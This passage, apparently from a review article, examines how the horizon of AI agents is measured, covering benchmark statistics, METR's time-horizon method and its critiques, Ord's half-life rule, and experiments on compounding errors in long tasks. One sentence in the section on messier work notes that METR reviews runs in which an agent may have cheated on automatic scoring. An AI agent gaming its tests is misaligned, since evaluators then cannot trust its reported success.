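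Other comparison tables use different statistics. AgencyBench, a collection of long tasks modelled on practical work, reports average turns and average tokens. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on long command-line jobs, reports averages of about 231 episodes, 85 minutes and 9.9 million tokens. An episode here is one call to the model and the commands that follow from it, although many other papers use the word for a whole run. The published figure for OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld with longer jobs on a virtual computer, is over 250 steps.

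The figures of 250 for OSWorld 2.0 and 231 for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench don't establish which benchmark's tasks contain more work. A step on a virtual desktop may be a single click, while one reply at the command line can start a program that processes a thousand files, so the amount of work could differ greatly even though the figures are close.

The common measures depend on different things:

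| Measure | Meaning | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Actions in the longest recorded run | Wasteful agents, number of runs, any limit |
| Average | Total actions divided by the number of runs | Choice of agents and tasks, early failures |
| Limit | Most actions that the designers allow | Budget and expected difficulty |
| Actions to complete | Estimated number needed to finish | The task and the route taken |
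| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Harness, reasoning, method of counting |
| Real time | Time from start to end on an ordinary clock | Speed of the model, tools and servers |
| Simulated time | Time that passes inside the environment | Designers' choice, early endings |

An average number of actions per task can hide two different groups of runs. Suppose an agent gives up on half of its tasks after 20 actions and finishes the others in 200. Its average is 110, which describes neither group. A lower average could mean that the agent became more efficient or that it gave up more often, so readers need separate figures for successful and failed runs.

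Limits on run length distort both averages and maximums. If the designers stop every run at 100 actions, a run that reaches 100 shows only that the agent hadn't finished by then. It might have needed 101 or 10,000. When many runs hit the limit, the recorded maximum is simply that limit. Removing the limit doesn't guarantee long runs. Goel and colleagues set none on FutureSim, but in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models still skipped through the days after the first.

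Token counts need the most care, because the harness usually sends the history again at every turn. One can count each piece of text once, when it first appears, or every time the model processes it. If each of n turns adds k new tokens and the harness always resends everything, the two totals are

new text = k × n

processed text = k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2.

A run of 200 turns with 500 tokens each produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens. If the harness resends the whole transcript at every turn, the model processes about 10 million tokens in total. Sending only recent text lowers that total. If a harness sends 30,000 tokens at each of 2,000 turns, as Backlund and Petersson's original harness could have done, the model processes 60 million tokens, even if few of them are new.

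GPT 5.5's longest reported FutureSim run used 12.4 million tokens. Goel and colleagues describe their token figures as unique tokens, which suggests that resent text is counted only once. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench reports 9.9 million tokens over 231 turns, or almost 43,000 per turn, compared with about 3,400 on FutureSim. The higher figure probably includes repeated text, because 43,000 tokens is a lot of new text for one turn but an ordinary amount of history for a harness to resend. The two totals may well measure different things, even though they are similar in size.

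The harness affects how many tokens and how much time a run takes, even when the model and task stay the same. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other also uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve their hidden reasoning between calls and compact long histories. When the model solved a game in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, ARC Prize found that the second harness used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, the second harness was about 3.66 times as fast. A table that gives only minutes or tokens would make the games seem shorter in the second harness.

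Cost doesn't follow the number of actions either. On FutureSim, a run with Qwen3.6 Plus cost about $150 and one with DeepSeek V4 Pro about $50, even though Qwen took the fewest actions of any model. Token prices differ, and models write different amounts before they act, so anyone planning to run a benchmark needs the cost as a separate figure.

A long run also doesn't necessarily test memory. In BALROG's default setup, the harness gives the model only the 16 most recent observations, so a model could play NetHack for thousands of steps while seeing only a short stretch of its own history at a time. FutureSim runs go through several rounds of compaction, and the agent can keep notes in files. Both benchmarks count as long-horizon, but the number of actions doesn't show how far back an agent must look to do well.

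Simulated time is the most consistent measure of horizon length, because every agent that reaches the end covers the same period. But it is a poor measure of the amount of work, since designers choose how much happens in a simulated day. If the agent can skip to the next morning, a simulated year may take only a few hundred calls.

### FutureSim and Vending-Bench 2 by four measures

These differences are large enough to reverse the order of two benchmarks. The comparison below uses GPT 5.5's run for FutureSim and the figure from Petersson's talk for Vending-Bench 2. The last row gives turns per simulated day.

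| Measure | FutureSim | Vending-Bench 2 | Longer or busier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in Goel and colleagues' table | 4,000 | 6,000 | Vending-Bench 2 |
| Turns in one run | 3,700 | About 2,000 | FutureSim |
| Simulated time | About 3 months | 1 year | Vending-Bench 2 |
| Turns per simulated day | About 41 | About 5.5 | FutureSim |

The first row compares tool calls with messages, so its order reflects only the difference in units. The other three rows show real differences. Vending-Bench 2 covers more time, which gives early decisions longer to affect the business. FutureSim involves far more activity per day, because the agent has hundreds of questions to answer and a large news archive to search.

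Even the second row depends on the choice of agent. The least active models on FutureSim made only about 500 tool calls, which would put FutureSim well below Vending-Bench 2. Which benchmark has the longer horizon also depends on the measure. A researcher studying how agents handle delayed consequences has reason to call Vending-Bench 2 the longer test, while one who wants to strain an agent's context window might prefer FutureSim.

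### What a horizon entry should contain

A comparison table can keep a single number for horizon length if it also gives enough information to interpret it. The unit matters most, including whether searches, messages from users and invalid attempts count. The table should also identify the statistic (maximum, average, limit or estimate) and what one run covers, such as one question, one game or a whole season.

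For measured runs, readers also need the model, its reasoning setting, the harness and the number of runs. Tables should give separate figures for successful and failed runs, along with the limit and the share of runs that reached it. Token counts should come with a note on whether they include resent text. Citing a source for each number also helps, as the search for the source of ARC-AGI-3's 7,800 figure shows.

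Most of this fits in a note under the table. The note for FutureSim could read "about 4,000 tool calls; most active of five models, three runs each; GPT 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort in Codex; no limit; one run covers 330 questions and three simulated months." The note for BALROG could read "10,000 to 100,000 turns to complete NetHack, estimated; no model completed it; lengths of model runs not reported." These notes would show readers that the two numbers don't belong in the same ranking.

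## Horizon measured in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Its researchers time skilled workers on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's 50% time horizon.

"Horizon" therefore has two meanings in this field. Goel and colleagues' table uses it for the length of a benchmark's runs, counted in actions, while METR uses it to describe a model's results on METR's tasks. Neither figure measures how long an agent can work unattended. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon may need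 well under an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. These are some of them:

| Task | Human time |
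|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times the speed | 8 hours |

The researchers hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed over 800 attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

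Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. For tasks that produce a numerical score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level. For example, the seven research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark all count as eight hours long, and their pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results. If t is a task's human time and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

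p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The researchers fit h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would pass 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

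A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, so the chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whose working time?

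A horizon in hours depends on which people the researchers time. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on real changes to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours would therefore take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

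The calculation uses only successful attempts, although people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

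The growth rate changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that varies with task length could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, which would cause such an error.

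Kwa and colleagues may have run into this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the estimates may be too short, especially for the easier bugs, which would make progress look faster than it was.

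### Published horizons since March 2025

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table lists some of METR's horizons and the set of tasks used to measure each.

| Model | 50% horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Original |
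| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | November 2026 update |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR has changed the tasks. In January 2026, it moved to a 228-task set called Time Horizon 1.1 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models with new testing software (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR points out that most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

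The confidence intervals became even wider as models improved. To locate the 50% point, researchers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that there are only a few of the longest tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. David Rein, Cotra's colleague at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

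On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The set included some longer tasks, but too few to distinguish between models at that level. A published horizon above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 therefore shows that a model is near the top of the measurable range, but the exact value means little.

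METR's next update, published on November 20, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is more than twice the old 16-hour limit, so this figure depends heavily on the new tasks. The human completion times for those tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

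### Ord's constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, so it would help to know how quickly the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

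p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. If a task becomes twice as long, the chance of success is squared, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many parts, all of which the agent must get right.

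To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.322 × h.

METR's more exact estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, so Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. For 15-minute tasks, the rule predicts 84% success, where METR's curve gives 80%. Ord considers this difference within the margin of error.

Later results also show shorter 80% horizons than Ord's rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, while the rule predicts 44 minutes from the model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the rule implies about three times. These results aren't independent, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. Still,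 they suggest that agents fail more often on short tasks than a single constant failure rate predicts.

AI agents may succeed more often on long tasks than Ord's rule predicts. At four times the 50% horizon, the rule gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's formula with β = 1, which roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives 20%. Ord explains such a pattern by noting that some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time. Each task could have its own constant failure rate, but the average success rate across easy and hard tasks would fall quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks got longer.

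GPT-5's results support this explanation. If every task of about two hours had the same failure rate, six attempts at one task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5's attempts all had the same result on about two thirds of such tasks. Much of what looks like chance in a 50% horizon is therefore variation between tasks. A few trial runs may be a better guide than an agent's horizon to whether it can do a particular job.

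Ord also suggests that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, because otherwise a single failed part would not ruin the task. The evidence from METR's runs is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 sampled failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

People's success rate seems to fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, it was about 50% at an hour and a half and more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would put it far lower. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but the data also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the success curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

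Under the rule, the horizon at 99% reliability is about one seventieth of the horizon at 50%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon is under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. These rises represent equal improvements in ability only if difficulty for a model increases steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

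They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it. In their simpler version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f is the same for all models and can be steep or flat, but it never decreases as human time increases. The fuller version uses item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from right and wrong answers. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time and partly on other features.

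The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is typically not much harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions beat a straight-line fit on all 12 accuracy measures, although the improvement for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the three fits were almost the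 same, so the correction changes the older part of the chart more than the recent part.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that, after rescaling, their ability estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

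The same problem could return as METR adds longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. Without checking the relationship on the new tasks, a reader can't tell how large a step it is from 16 hours to a working week.

### Messier work

The method requires tasks with a defined end, so that researchers know when to stop timing, and a success test that is the same for people and agents. Automatic scoring makes the testing practical because METR runs each new model about a thousand times, although its staff still review runs in which an agent may have cheated. These requirements exclude much ordinary work, which has no clear end or depends on somebody's judgement.

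Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that this selection overstates the models' abilities. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, especially when they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. But success rates rose at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show whether progress is slower on work that isn't.

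METR's *Research Update* (2025), a follow-up study, examined what automatic scoring misses. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real jobs from open-source software projects, and the researchers ran the tests that human developers had written for their own solutions. On the 18 tasks studied, the agent often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Missing instructions of the kind that Pu and colleagues studied probably weren't the cause, since METR's researchers had read every task description and judged that none required private knowledge. METR cautions against relying on the exact numbers from such a small study.

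Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

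The measure doesn't work on some sets of tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model could do it. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, researchers can still fit a curve, but the point where it crosses 50% has no useful meaning.

METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

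Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's horizons don't apply directly to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from Epoch AI's index of general capability instead of measuring them directly, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. The gap is in the same direction as METR's own findings on messier work.

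### Could a simulated business have a human time?

Vending-Bench 2 ends after a simulated year, but it has no test for success. A person could skip through the year in a few minutes or spend weeks on it, and both attempts would count as finished. Completion time would depend mainly on how much effort that person chose to make.

The designers could set a target, such as ending the year with $20,000, and time the people who reach it, but the result would depend on the target chosen. Earnings might also be only weakly related to hours worked, since finding one cheap supplier could be worth more than many hours of careful pricing. Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn doesn't help, because it doesn't include working hours.

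METR's treatment of RE-Bench suggests a more practical approach. The designers could give people eight hours with the simulation and count an agent as passing an eight-hour task if it at least matched their average balance. This would give only one point on METR's curve, so researchers would need many simulations with different time allowances to calculate a horizon.

Luck is another obstacle. On KellyBench, the same model made a large profit in one run and a large loss in another, so a pass mark at breaking even would reward luck as well as skill. Researchers could run each agent many more times, but that would be expensive, and they would also need repeated attempts by people.

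METR also counts work as one task only if it does not divide easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Much of FutureSim would fail this test, however many actions a run contains, because different agents could each answer some of its questions. Vending-Bench 2 is a better candidate for one long task, because the stock and cash available on any day depend on what the agent did before.

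## Controlled experiments on task length

Tasks that take people longer usually have more steps, but they may also have harder steps, or steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. METR's curves can't separate these factors, because all three add to human working time. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use two programming jobs to illustrate the difference between having many steps and having steps that depend on each other. A hundred unrelated renamings are a lot of work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. Changing a database's structure, then the storage code, interface and client program that rely on it, takes fewer steps, but each builds on the one before.

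### The compounding formula

Suppose a run has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, whatever happened earlier. If the agent can't repair a failed step, the run succeeds only when every step does, so

P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Ord's rule is the same model, with task length measured in minutes of human working time instead of steps.

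Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to find how long a run can get before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

n = log s / log p.

The chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps with p at 99%, and after about 693 steps with p at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny in a test of single steps can therefore make an agent useful for jobs ten times as long.

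*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) provides a real example from Replit, whose users build software by sending requests to an agent. The benchmark has 17 web products and 544 test plans, or 32 per product, and a product counts as working only if it passes all of its plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a working product in at most 65% of attempts. At a 98% pass rate, the formula predicts a working product in about 52% of attempts (0.98³²), so the models did no worse than predicted. They may have done better because failures cluster in a few bad builds. Over three releases of one model family, the share of working products rose from 3% to 53% on the public part of the benchmark. Under the formula, a rise from about 90% to 98% in the pass rate on single plans is enough to produce that increase.

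Peng and colleagues recommend using such a prediction as a baseline. Researchers would test an agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct state, and multiply the success rates. They would then compare the product with the agent's success on the whole task:

horizon residual = log(predicted success / observed success).

A low success rate on a long task isn't enough to show that length itself causes failures. For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is log(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.4, and something other than the number of repairs must explain the shortfall.

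### Recovery and earlier mistakes

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because its assumptions don't always hold. Many mistakes can be repaired, for example. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five, only 0.2% of steps do lasting harm, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%. The same agent may do much worse in an environment that gives no sign of its mistakes.

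Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models track a changing state over many turns. They edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary the number of errors, but kept its format and the tested turn the same. As Peng and colleagues describe the result, models were more accurate when the history contained fewer errors. The length of the history can't explain this, because it was the same in both conditions. But the task was artificial, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in ordinary work.

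This effect doesn't always change the formula's prediction. If a single mistake ruins the run, later ones don't change the outcome. Earlier mistakes matter when the agent could still have recovered, when each step earns its own credit, or when a step passes its check but leaves a hidden flaw, such as badly organised code that makes the next change harder.

### Making tasks longer on purpose

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length directly. They define a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. If an agent clicks a broken button 50 times, that adds to the number of actions in its run but doesn't change H*. However, somebody has to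 work out the ideal solution to determine H*.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. In depth extension, they inserted necessary steps into an existing task, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filters in a database query. In breadth extension, which they used for website and simulated-robot tasks, they combined several independent tasks into one, so H* became the sum of their horizons plus any actions needed to coordinate them. Each longer set of tasks also contained all the shorter ones.

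GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on websites, operating systems, databases and robot tasks, with three runs per task set. As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and later for operating systems and databases, while robot tasks became much harder with even a small extension. But subtasks vary in size, and one web subtask can contain eight actions, so these results don't show that agents can take fewer actions on websites than in databases.

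A plateau followed by a sharp drop doesn't fit the compounding formula well. With p at 80%, success over one to five subtasks would be 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%, so the largest drop would come first. The measured pattern suggests that the chance of success per subtask falls as tasks get longer. This could be because the agent loses track of earlier information, or because the added steps are harder than the original ones. Including the shorter tasks in each longer set doesn't rule out the second explanation. Breadth extension would have allowed a direct test, since the researchers could have predicted success on the combined task by multiplying the success rates on the separate tasks, but they didn't do this.

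Wang and colleagues also sorted failures into seven types:

- **Environment:** the agent doesn't notice that the world has changed or that a command has failed.
- **Instruction:** it misunderstands the request.
- **False assumption:** it acts on something it never checked.
- **Planning error:** it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** it ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context window.
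- **History error accumulation:** it builds on an earlier mistake.
- **Memory limitation:** it has lost information that no longer fits in the window.

They consider the last three types rare in short tasks and conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. The evidence for this change is weak. Their main chart divides the failures by area, not length, so it can't show how the mix changes as tasks get longer. A language model assigned the labels, and a run can have several. On 40 test runs, its labels agreed well with one expert's (a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). The labels describe how a run failed, so even accurate ones wouldn't prove that its length was the cause.

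### Hidden objects and repeated actions

A robot has to put a lipstick into a bag. The task is easy if the lipstick is in plain view, but harder if it could be in any of several drawers or if somebody moves it halfway through. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, argue that a count of actions misses this difference. They propose a "task-state horizon", which describes how much an agent must keep track of. Its three parts come from the shortest solution to a task:

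- **Maintenance:** the longest time, in steps, for which the agent must remember a fact that it has seen.
- **Exploration:** the most actions it must take to uncover a single hidden fact.
- **Updating:** the number of needed facts that change during the task.

Wang and Li built 84 simulated scenes in which an agent tidies tabletops or carries out jobs in several rooms. Each scene had a normal version and six with a disturbance, such as a failed action or an object that moves. Fifteen models attempted every version, totaling 8,820 runs. Most runs used text descriptions of the visible objects instead of camera images. The shortest solutions averaged about 22 actions, and the agents had a limit of 100.

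The researchers then compared scenes by their average success across all models and found that the length of the shortest solution and the number of subgoals were only moderately correlated with success. Their results for each scene give rank correlations of roughly −0.5 on tabletops and −0.4 indoors for solution length, and −0.3 and −0.45 for the number of subgoals. (A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as the measure rises, and 0 that there is no such pattern.) For example, two toy-tidying scenes both took at least 31 actions and had the same number of subgoals, 16, but agents succeeded in 14% of runs on one and 35% on the other.

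Some measures of the agents' behaviour were more closely related to success. On tabletops, the share of attempted actions that were possible in the current state had the strongest correlation with success, at 0.69. Indoors, the strongest correlation was with the share of actions that needlessly repeated earlier ones, at −0.71. Wang and Li interpret both as measures of how well agents keep track of the state of the world.

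The comparison is uneven, though, because solution length and subgoal count are properties of the task, known before anyone runs an agent, while the two stronger measures come from the same runs as the success rates. A failing agent will often repeat itself whatever the original problem was, so these two measures are partly symptoms of failure and can't be used to predict which new tasks will be hard. The task-state horizon could be used this way, since it comes from the task alone, but Wang and Li leave its correlation with success out of their main comparison.

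The disturbances provide better evidence because the researchers introduced them deliberately. Both can require extra actions, but hiding a needed object behind another lowered tabletop success by 10.4 percentage points, while adding another object to put away lowered it by 4.3 points. Each disturbance took effect in about 60% of the tabletop runs. Hiding an object also lowered success more indoors, by 4.4 points compared with 1.2, although it occurred in only about a quarter of those runs.

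### The same work alone and in a chain

Another approach is to test the same work in two settings. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this with 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. The projects come from people with varied backgrounds. Later stages of a project use decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones, and a run can take thousands of steps. The best model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no agent completed a whole project.

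It is unsurprising that no projects were finished, since an agent that completes 38.5% of subtasks would finish a project with only five of them less than 1% of the time, even if they were independent. A more informative result is that agents did substantially worse on a subset of subtasks inside the full projects than on the same subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring criteria. Compounding can't directly explain this, because each subtask has its own score. But inside a project, an agent may have faulty files from an earlier stage, a long history to read and less of its budget left, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

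*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 programming tasks with a total of 227 rounds of requests. In one task, the agent spends 15 rounds building a command-line tool for processing data. Round 5 replaces how the tool checks that files are intact, round 10 changes how it records those checks, and round 15 changes another part of the tool. The tests after each round cover all the requirements still in force, so an agent can fail by breaking an older feature while implementing the latest request.

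In the persistent condition, the agent keeps working on its own code in one continuous session. The run stops at the first failed round, and all later rounds score zero. Each agent gets four attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it. In the single-round condition, the researchers first update the code with their own correct solution, and the agent then gets one attempt at the next request.

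| Model | Single rounds, correct starting code | Persistent rounds, own code | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57.3% | 29.4% | 15.4% |

For 12 of the 13 agents, the single-round score was about 22 to 40 points higher than the persistent score. The rankings also differed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first in the single-round condition but third in the persistent one. Across all agents, the pass rate in the persistent condition fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5, while in the single-round condition it stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. Shen and colleagues conclude that the accumulated state of the code causes much of the decline.

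However, their scoring rule would produce a large gap even if agents worked equally well on their own code, because once a run fails, every later round counts as a failure. Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 passed each round of a nine-round task, which is about the average length, independently 76.7% of the time. Its average persistent score would be 33% if all four attempts always had the same outcome and 69% if they were independent. Its actual score, 54.0%, is between the two. The same is true of the other three models in the table, so compounding alone could account for their gaps. Some of the weakest agents scored below this range, perhaps because the first round, which requires a substantial working system, is harder than the later ones.

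Shen and colleagues also report that when agents started from correct code, they could solve 57.0% of the rounds they had failed in the persistent condition. The figure was only 15.0% in round 1, where both conditions begin from the same state, which roughly indicates how often a new attempt succeeds by luck. It rose to 59.0% in round 7 and above 80% after round 12. If the failed rounds include ones that the agent never reached, the increase is much less surprising, because those rounds may have been easy. A fairer test would use only runs that had passed every round so far, and compare their chance of passing the next round with the chance when starting that round from correct code.

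The failures themselves show more direct signs of dependence. In advanced rounds, 18.2% of strong agents' failures came from breaking a feature that had worked before. Requests that contradicted or corrected earlier ones were also harder than simple additions in the early rounds. Still, most failures at every ability level came from not meeting a current requirement.

ChainSWE, a benchmark Peng and colleagues describe, avoids some of the scoring problem by measuring accuracy on each bug separately. It has 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier fixes in the chain were correct, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Each bug counts once in both conditions, so the number of bugs alone doesn't easily explain the 22.4-point drop. The drop may come from earlier bugs the agent never fixed, or from fixes that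 passed their tests but made later work harder.

### Separating the number of steps from dependence

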